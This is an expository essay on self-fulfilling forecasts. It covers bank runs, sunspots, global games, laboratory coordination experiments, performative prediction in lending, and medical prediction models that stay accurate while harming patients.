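A depositor who doesn't believe a forecast of bank failure may still do best to withdraw if they expect enough others to believe it. Suppose that 10% of depositors would withdraw regardless, and that the forecast reaches 80% of depositors, a quarter of whom believe it. If only the believers respond, total withdrawals are 28% and the bank survives. But if the sceptics think that half of the audience believes the forecast, they expect 46% to withdraw, so they withdraw too. Withdrawals then reach 82%, and the bank fails even though three-quarters of those who heard the forecast didn't believe it.

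The sceptics will run even if they don't overestimate the number of believers, as long as each expects the other sceptics to run. They then fully believe the forecast, for a reason unrelated to the forecaster's judgement. It is equally consistent for every sceptic to expect the others to ignore the forecast, in which case withdrawals stop at 28%. So even with r and the number of true believers fixed, the response function depends on what members of the audience expect each other to do.

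For this reasoning to start, sceptics have to know that other people heard the forecast. Imagine that the forecaster sends the same prediction to the same 80% by private letter. The quarter who believe it withdraw. A sceptic who doesn't know about the other letters has no reason to expect a run and stays, so the bank survives. A public announcement differs because it creates what game theorists call common knowledge: everybody knows the forecast, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. (Private answers can come close to this if people know that many others are asking the same source, as with millions of separate consultations of one AI model.)

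Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, cite what they call anecdotal evidence that a briefing by conference call to hundreds of participants moves the market more than the same information given to each of them separately, because callers also learn what the others have heard. They also cite an econometric study by Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, where the price per viewer is unusually high. Sellers of goods that people want partly because others buy them, such as computers and beer, pay the premium, while sellers of batteries do not. This evidence is indirect because it concerns what advertisers will pay for common knowledge, and it depends on Chwe's judgment of which products involve coordination.

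Morris and Shin's model can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Each investor has a private estimate of a project's quality, and all of them see the same public estimate. If the public estimate gets worse, a marginal investor needs a better private estimate to remain willing to invest. The *publicity multiplier* is the improvement the investor needs, divided by the improvement that would be enough if other people's behaviour didn't matter. Suppose that coordination matters when quality is between 0 and 1, and that both estimates have a standard error of 1. The multiplier can then reach about 2, in which case roughly half of the public estimate's effect comes from what investors infer from it about one another. If the private estimates have a standard error of 2 instead, the multiplier can reach about 4.4.

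### Signals that carry no information

The bank example doesn't explain why depositors would coordinate on one forecaster's announcement and not another's. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this kind of question in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if the two had agreed on nothing beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*. It stands out from the alternatives without being better than them, and each person expects the other to notice that it stands out. A forecaster everybody has heard of can be focal in the same way, so fame may matter in addition to the number of people who hear any given forecast.

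Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* gives a test of whether it makes sense to follow such a signal. A chance device picks an outcome and suggests an action to each player. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring theirs while the others follow. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with a couple who prefer different outings but would rather go together than apart. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they separate. If they choose by a coin toss that both can see, each averages 1.5, and neither gains by going to the other outing alone. A forecast that both will go to the concert, if they both believe it, has the same effect as the coin toss, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the couple.

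A public forecast can settle a game only on an outcome that people would want to stick to once they expected it, however great the forecaster's reach and credibility. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get 2 each if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6. A forecast that both will cooperate fails even if both believe it, because each then expects to get more by defecting.

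Private suggestions can achieve more than a public announcement. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, where each player can be bold or cautious. Two cautious players get 6 each, a bold player facing a cautious one gets 7 and leaves the other 2, and two bold players get nothing. Suppose a forecaster picks at random among the three outcomes that avoid a clash and tells each player only their own part. A player told to be cautious can't tell whether the other will be bold, so obeying gives 4 on average and disobeying gives 3.5. Both players average 5. With a public announcement, the forecaster could only choose among the game's ordinary equilibria, none of which gives both players more than about 4.7. If the forecaster told both players the whole plan, a player told to be cautious would switch to bold on learning that the other would be cautious too, and the plan would fail.

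In economics, signals that matter only because people expect them to are called *sunspots*, a joking reference to William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who tried to explain business cycles by real sunspots. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, use the term for any random event that leaves tastes, resources and technology unchanged, and ask whether self-fulfilling prophecies can have real effects when everyone is rational. They prove that sunspots don't affect anyone's consumption if everyone can trade in every market and agrees on the odds, because people dislike risk and insure one another against the sunspot in advance. If some people can't take part in the insurance market, for instance because they haven't been born yet, there is still an equilibrium in which sunspots don't matter, but there can also be others in which they affect what people consume.

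A forecast that contains no information is a sunspot in this sense, and in the bank model it could set off a run. But as Shell (2007) explains in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, if people know before they deposit that a run is coming, they won't deposit, and there will be no run. A run is therefore consistent with rational behavior only if it was uncertain beforehand. James Peck and Shell showed that when the chance of a bad sunspot is small enough, customers use the bank anyway, and the best contract for them allows an occasional run. The timing of a forecast matters for the same reason. A believed prediction of a run can come true if it is made after people have deposited their money, but an earlier one leaves the bank without customers.

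In other models, public signals can do less. *Sunspot Equilibrium* describes economies where randomness produces new outcomes. In the simple economy of *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (1987), this happens only if people observe the random event differently, as in the game of chicken. A signal everyone sees alike could at most select among outcomes that were possible there without it.

How often any of this happens outside models is a separate matter. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* notes that sunspots generally don't cause runs in practice. In the United States between 1863 and 1913, runs typically came at the peak of the business cycle, when creditors could see loan defaults ahead. That history suggests that a forecaster with nothing to go on would struggle to break a healthy bank. It is less reassuring about a forecaster who speaks up when the bank's assets are already in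 doubt. (Laboratory experiments can separate the two influences more cleanly than history can.)

### The argument for a single outcome

The most serious theoretical objection to this argument comes from *global games*, in which players are slightly unsure what game they are playing. Most models with two equilibria assume that everybody knows the underlying facts exactly and knows that everybody else does. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two actions, a tiny error in each player's private information can eliminate one of the equilibria.

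In an example from Morris and Shin, two people are deciding whether to invest in a project of quality θ. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests, and θ − 1 if not. When θ is between 0 and 1 and both know it, there are two equilibria: both invest, or neither does. A trusted forecaster could apparently determine which one occurs.

Now suppose that each person sees θ with a small independent error, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and has no other information about it. Anyone whose estimate is below 0 expects to lose by investing whatever the other person does, and so stays out. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 also stays out, because there is about a 24% chance that the other person's estimate is below 0, which makes the expected payoff from investing at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14. Repeating the argument rules out investing at every estimate below 0.15, then 0.25, 0.31,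 0.36 and so on, approaching 0.5. The same reasoning, starting with people whose estimates are high enough that they would invest whatever the other person does, rules out staying out at every estimate above 0.5. The only remaining strategy is to invest if your estimate is above 0.5. The cutoff stays at 0.5 however small the errors are.

Suppose the true quality is 0.3 and a famous forecaster announces that both people will invest. If both believed the forecast, both would invest and it would come true. But each person can reason that the other, whose estimate of the quality is near 0.3, has no good reason to invest. The objection is therefore compatible with the arithmetic of reach and credibility, but it implies that well-informed people would give the forecast no credibility.

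*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends this result to games with any number of players and actions, although which outcome survives can depend on the exact form of the errors. Adding sunspots doesn't help the forecaster. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, studied attacks on a currency and found that, with noisy private information, the equilibrium remains unique even if people can observe sunspots and are unsure about one another's strategies. Morris and Shin show that, when the errors are small, people can reach the same choice without the long chain of eliminations by treating every possible share of others investing as equally likely and picking the best response.

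### Public information brings the second outcome back

The example gave people nothing but private information. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, set out what happens when they also share a public source, in a model that fits a bank well. The bank has a strength θ and fails if the share of depositors who run is greater than θ. Running costs c and pays 1 if the bank fails. Each depositor has a private estimate of θ, and everyone sees the same public estimate. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the square of its standard error. Writing αx for private precision and αz for public precision, a result that Angeletos and Werning credit to Morris and Shin states that the equilibrium is unique for every possible public estimate if and only if

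αz / √αx ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.507

The proof is another slope argument. In equilibrium there is a critical strength θ* below which the bank fails, and it has to satisfy

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (αz/√αx) θ* = K

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and K is a constant that depends on c, the precisions and the public estimate. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is smallest at θ* = 0.5, where it equals √(2π). If αz/√αx is at most √(2π), the left side always rises as θ* increases, so it equals K only once. If the ratio is greater, the left side rises, falls and rises again, and for some public estimates there are three solutions.

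To see both sides of the condition, suppose that depositors' private estimates have a standard error of 0.1, so αx is 100 and its square root is 10. Suppose also that running costs half of what it pays when the bank fails, and that, by the public estimate, the bank can withstand a run by 50% of depositors.

| Standard error of public estimate | Public precision αz | αz/√αx | Critical strength θ* |
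|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 44.4 | 4.4 | 0.02, 0.50 or 0.98 |

With the less precise public estimate, the bank fails if its true strength is below 0.50 and survives otherwise. With the more precise estimate, there are three solutions: a calm equilibrium in which almost any bank survives, a panicky one in which almost any bank fails, and a third between them, like the unstable middle crossing of the earlier curves.

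The second outcome becomes possible again once the public estimate's standard error falls below about 0.2, when it is still only half as accurate as each depositor's own information. Public information has this effect because it helps depositors predict one another, which their private estimates do poorly. The public estimate also has to be fairly neutral, because a clearly good or clearly bad one leaves only one possible outcome. At a standard error of 0.15, both outcomes are possible only if the estimate puts the bank's strength between about 0.38 and 0.62.

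In this model, credibility is the precision that depositors attribute to the public source. If they treat a report with a true standard error of 0.15 as though its standard error were 0.25, they will behave as in the first row of the table, so greater trust alone can move a bank across the threshold. The model assumes a reach of 1, meaning that everybody sees the report.

Depositors may not know how reliable a source is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) distinguishes information that people know to be poor from information of unknown quality, and finds that the two push behaviour in different directions. Unknown quality leads more people to choose an action with a guaranteed payoff. Under certain conditions, enough of this ambiguity leaves only one equilibrium, whereas information known to be poor would allow several. In the paper's example of lenders deciding whether to renew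 a firm's debt, news of more ambiguous quality triggers a crisis. A forecaster whose reliability nobody can judge may therefore frighten people without gaining any ability to choose the outcome.

### An estimate of strength is not a forecast of failure

The public source in this calculation reports on the bank's fundamentals. A report that "the bank could withstand a run by half of its depositors" describes the bank's strength and can be accurate whether or not a run happens, whereas "the bank will fail" is a forecast of the outcome. In the second row of the table, a forecaster who publishes the estimate of strength can still choose between two stable forecasts of the outcome. The precision condition determines whether that choice exists, but it isn't a condition on the outcome forecast. It also doesn't cover a forecaster who announces only "the bank will fail", because depositors would then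 have to work out how much of the forecast reflects the bank's weakness and how much reflects a guess about other depositors.

Angeletos and Werning come closer to modeling an outcome forecast in a variant where the public signal is a noisy report of how many people are running. Their example is news coverage of a bank panic. Several equilibria exist if σε²σx is less than 1/√(2π), where σx is the standard error of private estimates and σε measures the noise in the report. If σx is 0.1, σε can be almost 2. The noise is on a stretched scale, where an error of 2 would make a run by half of the depositors look like a run by 2% or 98% of them. So even a very inaccurate report on the size of a run can allow several equilibria.

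In this variant, each depositor has only one sensible reaction to any report, but several different reports are each consistent with the behaviour they produce. A response function with several self-consistent forecasts has the same structure. The analogy is imperfect because people in the model react to a report on what they are doing at that moment, whereas a forecast describes what they will do later. Angeletos and Werning don't mean the model's timing literally, and they obtained similar results elsewhere with some people moving early and others observing them before acting.

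Market prices can play the same role as a published report. In the main model of *Crises and Prices*, people trade an asset before deciding whether to attack, and its price combines their private information. When that information is more accurate, they trade on it more aggressively, which makes the price more accurate too. Halving the error in private estimates cuts the error in the price to a quarter. Public precision then rises sixteenfold while the square root of private precision only doubles, so the ratio in the uniqueness condition becomes eight times as large. Sufficiently accurate private information therefore restores multiple outcomes, although it would leave only one if the precision of public information were fixed.

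If the asset's payout depends on the attack, its price can also have several equilibrium values. A high price discourages people from attacking, which raises the payout and so justifies the high price. A low price can likewise be justified by the attack it encourages, even if no forecaster announced that price.

The strength of this answer to the objection depends on how well prices pool information. Angeletos and Werning also consider an asset whose payout is only loosely related to the fundamentals that matter for the attack. Its price then contains some noise however well informed the traders are, and if private information is accurate enough, there is again only one equilibrium.

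## Do people follow a public forecast?

In theory, a forecast can determine the outcome of a coordination game if people believe it or expect enough others to act on it. Economists have tested this by having volunteers play coordination games for money and announcing random forecasts of the result. A random forecast contains no information about the game, so any effect must come from the announcement itself.

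### Forecasts from a coin toss

Duffy and Fisher (2005) ran the first direct test in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*. Five buyers and five sellers traded goods in a market where buyers' valuations and sellers' costs were high if the price came out at 150 or more, and low otherwise. Either a high or a low price could therefore come true if all the traders expected it. Before each of ten trading periods, the experimenters tossed a coin in public and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low".

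The price always followed the coin when traders submitted sealed bids, but only occasionally when they could watch one another's bids and offers arrive. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and Duffy and Fisher think the live bids gave them a chance to push the price toward the one they preferred.

When the experimenters replaced "high" and "low" in the announcement with "sunshine" and "rain", the sealed-bid market stopped following the coin, although everyone still saw the same announcement. People can coordinate on a signal only if they agree on which outcome it points to. A clear forecast meets this condition because it names the outcome.

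The traders as a group lost very little by following the coin, since neither price was better for everybody. A bank run is a harder test because everyone does better if nobody runs. *Do Sunspots Matter? Evidence from an Experimental Study of Bank Runs* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) reports 18 sessions, each with ten depositors who decided 50 times whether to withdraw their money or wait. Before each decision, everyone saw a forecast that withdrawals would be above or below the level at which withdrawing becomes the better choice. Depositors learned from the instructions that a random process generated the forecasts and that the experimenter knew no better than they did what would happen.

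In Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, waiting paid more than withdrawing only if enough depositors waited. The share required was 20% in six sessions, 70% in another six, and 90% in another six. In all three versions, everybody following the forecast would have been an equilibrium.

With the 20% requirement, depositors ignored the forecast. On average, 0.21 of the ten withdrew after a forecast of few withdrawals, and 0.26 after a forecast of many. With the 90% requirement, waiting was so risky that nearly everybody withdrew whatever the forecast was, an average of 8.09 after the reassuring forecast and 8.78 after the alarming one.

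With the 70% requirement, the forecast had a very large effect. In four of the six sessions, the bank switched between calm and panic with the forecasts throughout all 50 rounds. Average withdrawals in those sessions ranged from 0.36 to 2.14 after a reassuring forecast and from 7.79 to 8.54 after an alarming one. The bank never ran out of money after a reassuring forecast, but it did 71% to 86% of the time after an alarming one. In these four sessions, a forecaster who knew nothing could have made either forecast and usually been right.

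The other two sessions started the same way, but during two early spells of reassuring forecasts, withdrawals didn't fall enough for the forecasts to come true. The depositors later stopped responding to the forecasts, and both groups ended up close to a permanent run, after which only the alarming forecast came true.

Six practice rounds at the start of each session probably made the forecasts more persuasive, because the experimenters fixed the number of withdrawals in those rounds so that every forecast was right. Each forecast also had an 80% chance of being the same as the last, which gave people time to settle. Real depositors would have more at stake than the $14 or so that participants earned, and some would have their own information about the bank.

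The results show that circumstances can limit the effect of a false signal. In all 18 sessions, everyone heard the forecast and the theory allowed two outcomes, but the forecast had a strong effect only where people were unsure what the others would do. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, cite a similar finding by Julie Beugnot and co-authors, whose players did not coordinate on a random signal when another outcome was safer and paid more.

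People sometimes follow an announcement even when it leads them to a worse outcome. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019) set up a small economy in which each firm became more productive when other firms employed more people. The high-employment outcome paid everyone more than the low-employment one. Some groups still moved between the two in step with irrelevant announcements, while others appeared to settle permanently on one or the other.

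### When some people may not have heard

Fehr and colleagues varied something close to reach. They recruited 288 students in Berlin, divided them into groups of six, and paired them at random within each group for 80 rounds. In each round, both players picked a number from 0 to 100, and they earned more the closer their numbers were. Matching on any number earned both players the maximum. Without a signal, players quickly settled on 50, which limits the loss if the other person picks something unexpected.

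The experimenters then added random signals of 0 or 100. A player who follows a signal chooses a number 50 points from the safe choice, so the average distance from 50 measures how strongly the signals influence players' choices.

| What the players saw | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|
| No signal | 0.81 |
| Separate signals that agreed 62.5% of the time | 2.51 |
| Separate signals that agreed 90.5% of the time | 17.25 |
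| One signal, which each player received with 90% probability | 13.86 |
| One public signal | 46.69 |
| One public signal and one private signal each | 31.57 |

All six groups that saw only a single public signal learned to follow it, without practice rounds to build trust. When each player had a 10% chance of missing the signal, only two of six groups followed it, and the other four settled on 50. Reducing the signal's reach by a tenth cut its average pull by about 70%. Most of that drop came from players who did receive the signal, whose average distance from 50 was only 14.83, presumably because they couldn't count on their partner having seen it.

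Reach mattered so much because, with these payoffs, a player's best choice is the average of what the partner might pick. Suppose the signal is 100, and a partner who misses it will pick 50. If a partner who sees it will pick 100, the best choice is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. But the partner can work this out too, which lowers the best choice to 90.5, then to about 86, and eventually to 50. The best choice changes by 0.9 for each point of change in the informed partner's pick, so the slope equals the signal's reach. When the slope is below 1, only one number is self-consistent, in this case 50. At a reach of 1 the slope is 1, and every number from 0 to 100 is self-consistent, as in Chan's rule.

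A bank run doesn't unravel in this way because depositors don't have to match the average withdrawal, only judge whether enough people will withdraw to break the bank. For the bank that fails at 40%, a forecast that reaches a third of depositors can be enough. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* supports this distinction with a similar experiment, in which players chose between a safe action and a risky one that paid more if the other player also took it. Without a recommendation, most failed to reach the better outcome, but most succeeded when they received one, whether it was common knowledge or only almost common knowledge. Imperfect publicity therefore weakens a forecast much less when people choose between two options, at least when they would all prefer the recommended outcome.

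Two of Fehr and colleagues' groups followed the signal even though it might not reach everyone, which perfect reasoners would not have done. Such mistakes cost players little. In the version where separate signals agreed 90.5% of the time, a player whose partner followed the signal could expect €1.81 from doing the same and €1.83 from the best possible reply. A theory that assumes perfect reasoning may therefore understate how often people follow imperfectly shared forecasts.

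Competing signals also weakened the public one. Switching the public signal from 0 to 100 moved players' choices by 93.4 points on average when it was the only signal, but by 61.3 points when each player also had a private signal. Players followed the public signal less closely even when their private signal agreed with it. Two public signals were easier to handle because both players could see when the signals conflicted. Players then chose numbers close to 50, so the signals cancelled each other out. When the two signals agreed, players followed them about as closely as they had followed a single public signal. A forecaster may therefore lose influence when people in the audience start to consult private sources, even if nobody's opinion of the forecaster has changed.

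### Who is giving the advice

In the bank-run and coin-toss experiments, people followed announcements from sources they knew had no special insight. Other experiments came closer to testing credibility by keeping the message the same and changing its source.

In one game in *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), two players earned nothing unless they made the same choice, and one of the matching choices paid both of them more than the others. The experimenter recommended one of the lower-paying choices. *How effective is advice from interested parties?* (Kuang, Weber and Dana, 2007) reports that 48% of players followed the recommendation, and that Brandts and MacLeod found 31% did so in a different game.

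Kuang and colleagues replicated the result with choices a, b and c, which paid each player 6, 5 and 4 points respectively if both made the same choice. Without advice, all 20 players chose a. When the experimenter recommended b, 9 of 18 chose it. They then added a third person, who made no choice but earned 5 points if both players chose b, and nothing otherwise. This gave players a reason to choose b out of fairness, and 11 of 18 chose it without advice.

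When the third person, who had a stake in the game, recommended b, 20 of 32 players (63%) chose it, so the advice had essentially no effect. When a student with no stake made the same recommendation, 26 of 32 (81%) chose b. The effect on pairs was larger, because a pair earns nothing unless both players make the same choice. Both players chose b in 75% of the groups advised by the student and in 31% of those advised by the third person.

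The neutral adviser knew no more about the game than the players did, so they weren't deferring to expertise. They may have discounted the interested adviser because the advice was self-serving, or because they expected their partners to discount it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It was also small, and the difference between 81% and 63% is significant only at about the 5% level in a one-tailed test. Advice on what to do isn't quite the same as a forecast of what others will do. But the instructions pointed out that anyone who expected the other player to follow the advice should follow it too, and a forecast works the same way in a coordination game.

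These results don't measure the effect of skill or a good record, either of which might earn more deference than a lack of self-interest does. They do show that two sources with the same reach and message can have very different effects.

### Public facts had less effect than public forecasts

People might also coordinate on public information about the underlying facts. The theory of global games implies that such information brings back multiple equilibria. If it does, outcomes should be harder to predict when everyone sees the same facts than when each person has only a private estimate.

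*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment in which groups of 15 played a game modelled on a speculative attack, where traders sell a currency to force a devaluation. Each player chose between a safe payment and an attack that paid only if enough others also attacked. The number needed depended on the state of the economy. In some sessions everyone saw that state exactly, and in others each player saw only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of it.

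Players behaved similarly in both kinds of session. They attacked when the economy was weak enough and held back otherwise, and the point at which they switched was about equally predictable. They were somewhat more willing to attack when information was public, which brought them closer to the outcome that paid them most.

This is evidence against the idea that public information alone leaves the outcome unpredictable. The facts remained a good guide to what people would do, even in sessions where the theory allowed several outcomes. But nobody in this experiment announced a forecast, so it doesn't show that people would have ignored one. All the facts were also public in the bank-run experiment, and depositors there responded strongly to a forecast at the 70% requirement. Players may use the facts to coordinate when they have nothing better, and switch to an announcement when one is available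 and the facts don't clearly favour either choice.

Information about other people's behaviour can have a larger effect. In Cheung's laboratory study of speculative attacks, attacks succeeded in 233 of 344 possible cases. They were more likely to succeed when traders could see either the state of the economy or how many others were already attacking. The presence of one large trader raised the success rate further, and small traders who had experience with large ones responded more to the public information. Making the large trader bigger or better informed didn't significantly increase its impact. A prominent participant can therefore make others more responsive without knowing more than they do.

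### Outside the laboratory

The experimenters built several possible outcomes into these games. Their results show how people choose among outcomes, but not how often people face such a choice in banking, markets or elections. Evidence from outside the laboratory could help answer that question, but forecasts there usually reflect facts that also affect the outcome, so the effect of the forecast is difficult to separate from the effect of those facts.

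Arifovic and Jiang give several examples of public statements that may have influenced depositors or investors. In June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether the American bank IndyMac was viable, and people later blamed the letter for a panic among its depositors. Gade and co-authors studied the euro crisis from January 2009 to October 2011 and found that positive words in political statements reduced the extra interest that Greece, Ireland and Portugal paid compared with Germany, while negative words increased it. In both cases, a critic can reply that the speaker was reacting to bad news that depositors or investors would have discovered anyway.

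Researchers sometimes look instead for crises that the facts can't explain. Arifovic and Jiang describe work by Calomiris and Mason on bank failures in the Great Depression. Measures of each bank's condition and of the local, regional and national economy explained the risk of failure well in the crises of late 1930, mid-1931 and late 1931, but couldn't explain a large increase in early 1933. Self-fulfilling panic could explain that increase, but so could missing data on the banks. Even if panic was the cause, the method doesn't identify an announcement that set it off. Evidence on economic forecasters is also mixed. Fehr and colleagues cite one study that finds self-fulfilling beliefs play a part in major recessions, and another that rules out professional forecasts as a source of fluctuations in output.

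Ordinary records are often not enough to show how much a prediction contributed to an outcome. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default will charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) use this example in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, citing work by Gustavo Manso, and ask when a lender's data are enough to determine the prediction's contribution.

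Suppose a lender predicts that a certain type of borrower has a 12% chance of default, and 12% of them default. The prediction might have had no effect, in which case the response function is flat at 12%. Or it might have doubled the risk. If these borrowers would have had a 6% risk without a prediction, and each point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk, the response function is f(q) = 0.06 + 0.5q, and a prediction of 12% is self-consistent. The lender's records would look the same in both cases. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the lender's model always gives the same prediction to borrowers with the same characteristics, such records can't in general identify the effect, even if they include every prediction.

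The simplest remedy is for the lender to randomly give some of these borrowers a prediction of 10% and others 14%, and set interest rates accordingly. If predictions have no effect, 12% of each group will default. If the second explanation is right, 11% of the first group and 13% of the second will default. Detecting this difference reliably takes roughly 4,000 borrowers in each group, which a large lender would have.

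Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that two other features of a prediction system can take the place of deliberate randomness. The first is rounding. If the lender sorts borrowers into a few risk grades, two nearly identical people can receive different grades, and a jump in defaults at the boundary points to an effect of the grade. The second is a predictive model that depends on borrowers' characteristics in a more complicated way than default itself does. Some of the variation in its predictions is then connected to default only through the effect of the predictions.

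Their method assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about. That is reasonable for many loans, but it rules out bank runs, where a prediction changes one depositor's behaviour and so everyone else's best choice. They leave such spillovers to later work. A lender that measured the effect of predictions on individual borrowers could therefore underestimate the effect of a forecast that everybody hears.

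Such randomised changes can also be used to measure a firm's performative power. The measured effect of one change is a lower limit on that power, since another action open to the firm might move people further. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect performative power to a distinction between learning and steering. A firm can improve its predictions by learning to predict people as they are, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. As with Merton's prophet, a good record doesn't show which the firm has done.

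### When a harmful prediction keeps a good score

Medicine is an especially clear case because hospital rules can turn a prediction directly into a treatment decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients while its usual accuracy score stays the same or improves. The proof covers a simplified hospital and doesn't show how often real models cause such harm.

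In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats everyone with a certain disease, and 70% of one group of patients survive, compared with 40% of another group of the same size. A new model predicts both rates correctly. The treatment is burdensome, so the hospital reserves it for patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. The second group no longer gets the treatment, and its survival rate falls from 40% to 20%.

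Hospitals often judge a model by its *discrimination*, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. The standard score is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, the score rises from about 0.65 to about 0.75 after the hospital starts using the model, because the patients with the worse prediction now do even worse.

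Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if this score doesn't fall once doctors start to use it. This is looser than the definition f(q) = q. The 40% prediction isn't self-consistent, because publishing it leads to 20% survival. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20% for these patients, doctors will continue to withhold the treatment, and 20% will survive. The harmful prediction is then self-consistent, and nothing in the new data contradicts it.

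With a different cutoff, two predictions could come true for the same patients. If the hospital treated everyone with a predicted chance of survival above 30%, a prediction of 40% would lead to treatment and a 40% survival rate, while a prediction of 20% would lead to no treatment and a 20% survival rate. The two accurate predictions are 20 points apart because treatment raises survival by that much. Treatment switches from no to yes at the cutoff, and under this rule the model fully determines the decision, whatever individual doctors think of it.

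Checking calibration would have revealed the original model's error, since it predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which fits the old data perfectly can stay calibrated after deployment only if using it hasn't changed outcomes. This means the hospital either treats the same patients as before or has changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. A useful model will often fail the same check because it has changed what happens to patients. The hospital has to find out whether the change helped them, which it can't do by comparing predictions with outcomes.

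The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone alike, or at least ignored the characteristic that the new model uses. It also covers only treatments that go to patients with good predicted outcomes. Doctors give cholesterol drugs, for example, to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, so predicting a heart attack tends to help prevent it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to future work.

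### Reach, credibility and a steep response

The evidence on reach comes mostly from the top of its range. Every depositor in the bank-run experiment saw the forecast, and Fehr and colleagues compared a reach of 100% with one of 90%. These experiments didn't test the levels of reach at which a forecaster with a growing audience would first gain a second accurate forecast. They suggest that people care who else has heard a forecast, so a forecaster whose audience is visibly large may have more influence than one whose equally large audience is hidden.

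We can roughly estimate credibility from the figures in Kuang and colleagues. Without advice, 39% of players didn't choose b. Neutral advice reduced this to 19%, as though it had won over about half of them, while interested advice won over about 4%. If we take these shares as values of c and assume a reach of 1, the neutral adviser had an influence of about 0.5 and the interested one about 0.04. These values are imprecise because the samples are small, and they combine trust in the adviser with guesses about the other player. Still, in the balanced bank of the squared-odds example, a second accurate forecast requires an influence above 0.5, so the neutral adviser would be close to the threshold and the interested one far below it.

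How sharply people responded to the forecast made the largest difference. In the bank-run experiment, replacing a reassuring forecast with an alarming one changed the share of depositors who withdrew by half a percentage point when waiting was safe, by 7 points when it was very risky, and by 51 points when the risk was intermediate. Forecasts that would come true can't be further apart than the largest change an announcement can produce. So unless some other announcement would have had a stronger effect, all such forecasts for the safest bank lay within half a point of one another, even though every depositor had heard the forecast.

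## When a trusted forecast defeats itself

A forecaster's greater influence widens the range of forecasts that would come true only if people's reactions push the event towards the forecast. Depositors who believe a bank will fail help to make it fail, but drivers who believe a road will jam take another route, which makes a jam less likely. When people react against forecasts as these drivers do, at most one of the possible forecasts of an event would come true, however much people trust the forecaster.

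If raising the announced chance of a jam never makes a jam more likely, at most one forecast can be self-consistent. Suppose 30% and 60% both were. Announcing 30% would produce a 30% chance of a jam and announcing 60% would produce a 60% chance, so raising the forecast would make a jam more likely, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to any two different forecasts. If the response function is also continuous, its curve must meet the diagonal, where the resulting chance equals the announced one, so exactly one forecast is self-consistent.

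This holds at every level of influence, because the response function, (1 − λ)p0 + λg(q), averages a constant with a falling curve and so never rises. Opposing reactions therefore guarantee a single accurate forecast whatever the values of λ and the slope of g, while with reinforcing reactions that guarantee depended on their product staying below 1.

### A road that people avoid

Take a road with an 80% chance of a jam if nobody publishes a forecast. If every driver heard and believed the forecast, drivers would avoid the road in proportion to the announced risk, so that g(q) = 1 − q. The response function is then

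f(q) = 0.8(1 − λ) + λ(1 − q)

and solving f(q) = q gives q = (0.8 + 0.2λ)/(1 + λ).

| Influence λ | Actual chance of a jam after a forecast of 80% | The only accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |

As the forecaster's influence grows, the accurate forecast moves from 80% to 50%, but there is always exactly one. A forecast of 80%, which would be accurate if the forecaster had no influence, becomes steadily less accurate and is off by 60 points at full influence.

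Drivers who overreact make the accurate forecast harder to find. Suppose their response follows the bank's squared-odds curve turned upside down, so that a fully believed forecast of 75% leaves only a 10% chance of a jam, and the baseline is 50%. At λ = 0.8, the road's forecaster can be right only by announcing 50%, whereas the bank's forecaster could be right with 11%, 50% or 89%. Announcing an 11% chance of a jam produces an 89% chance, and announcing 89% produces 11%, so a forecaster who starts slightly away from 50% and keeps revising the forecast to match the chance it produced will end up alternating between the two.

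The bank and road examples also show that a forecaster's influence doesn't determine how many accurate forecasts it can choose from. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* defines a prediction's power as the total distance between the response curve and the baseline. That distance is the same for both curves, but one forecaster has three accurate forecasts and the other has one.

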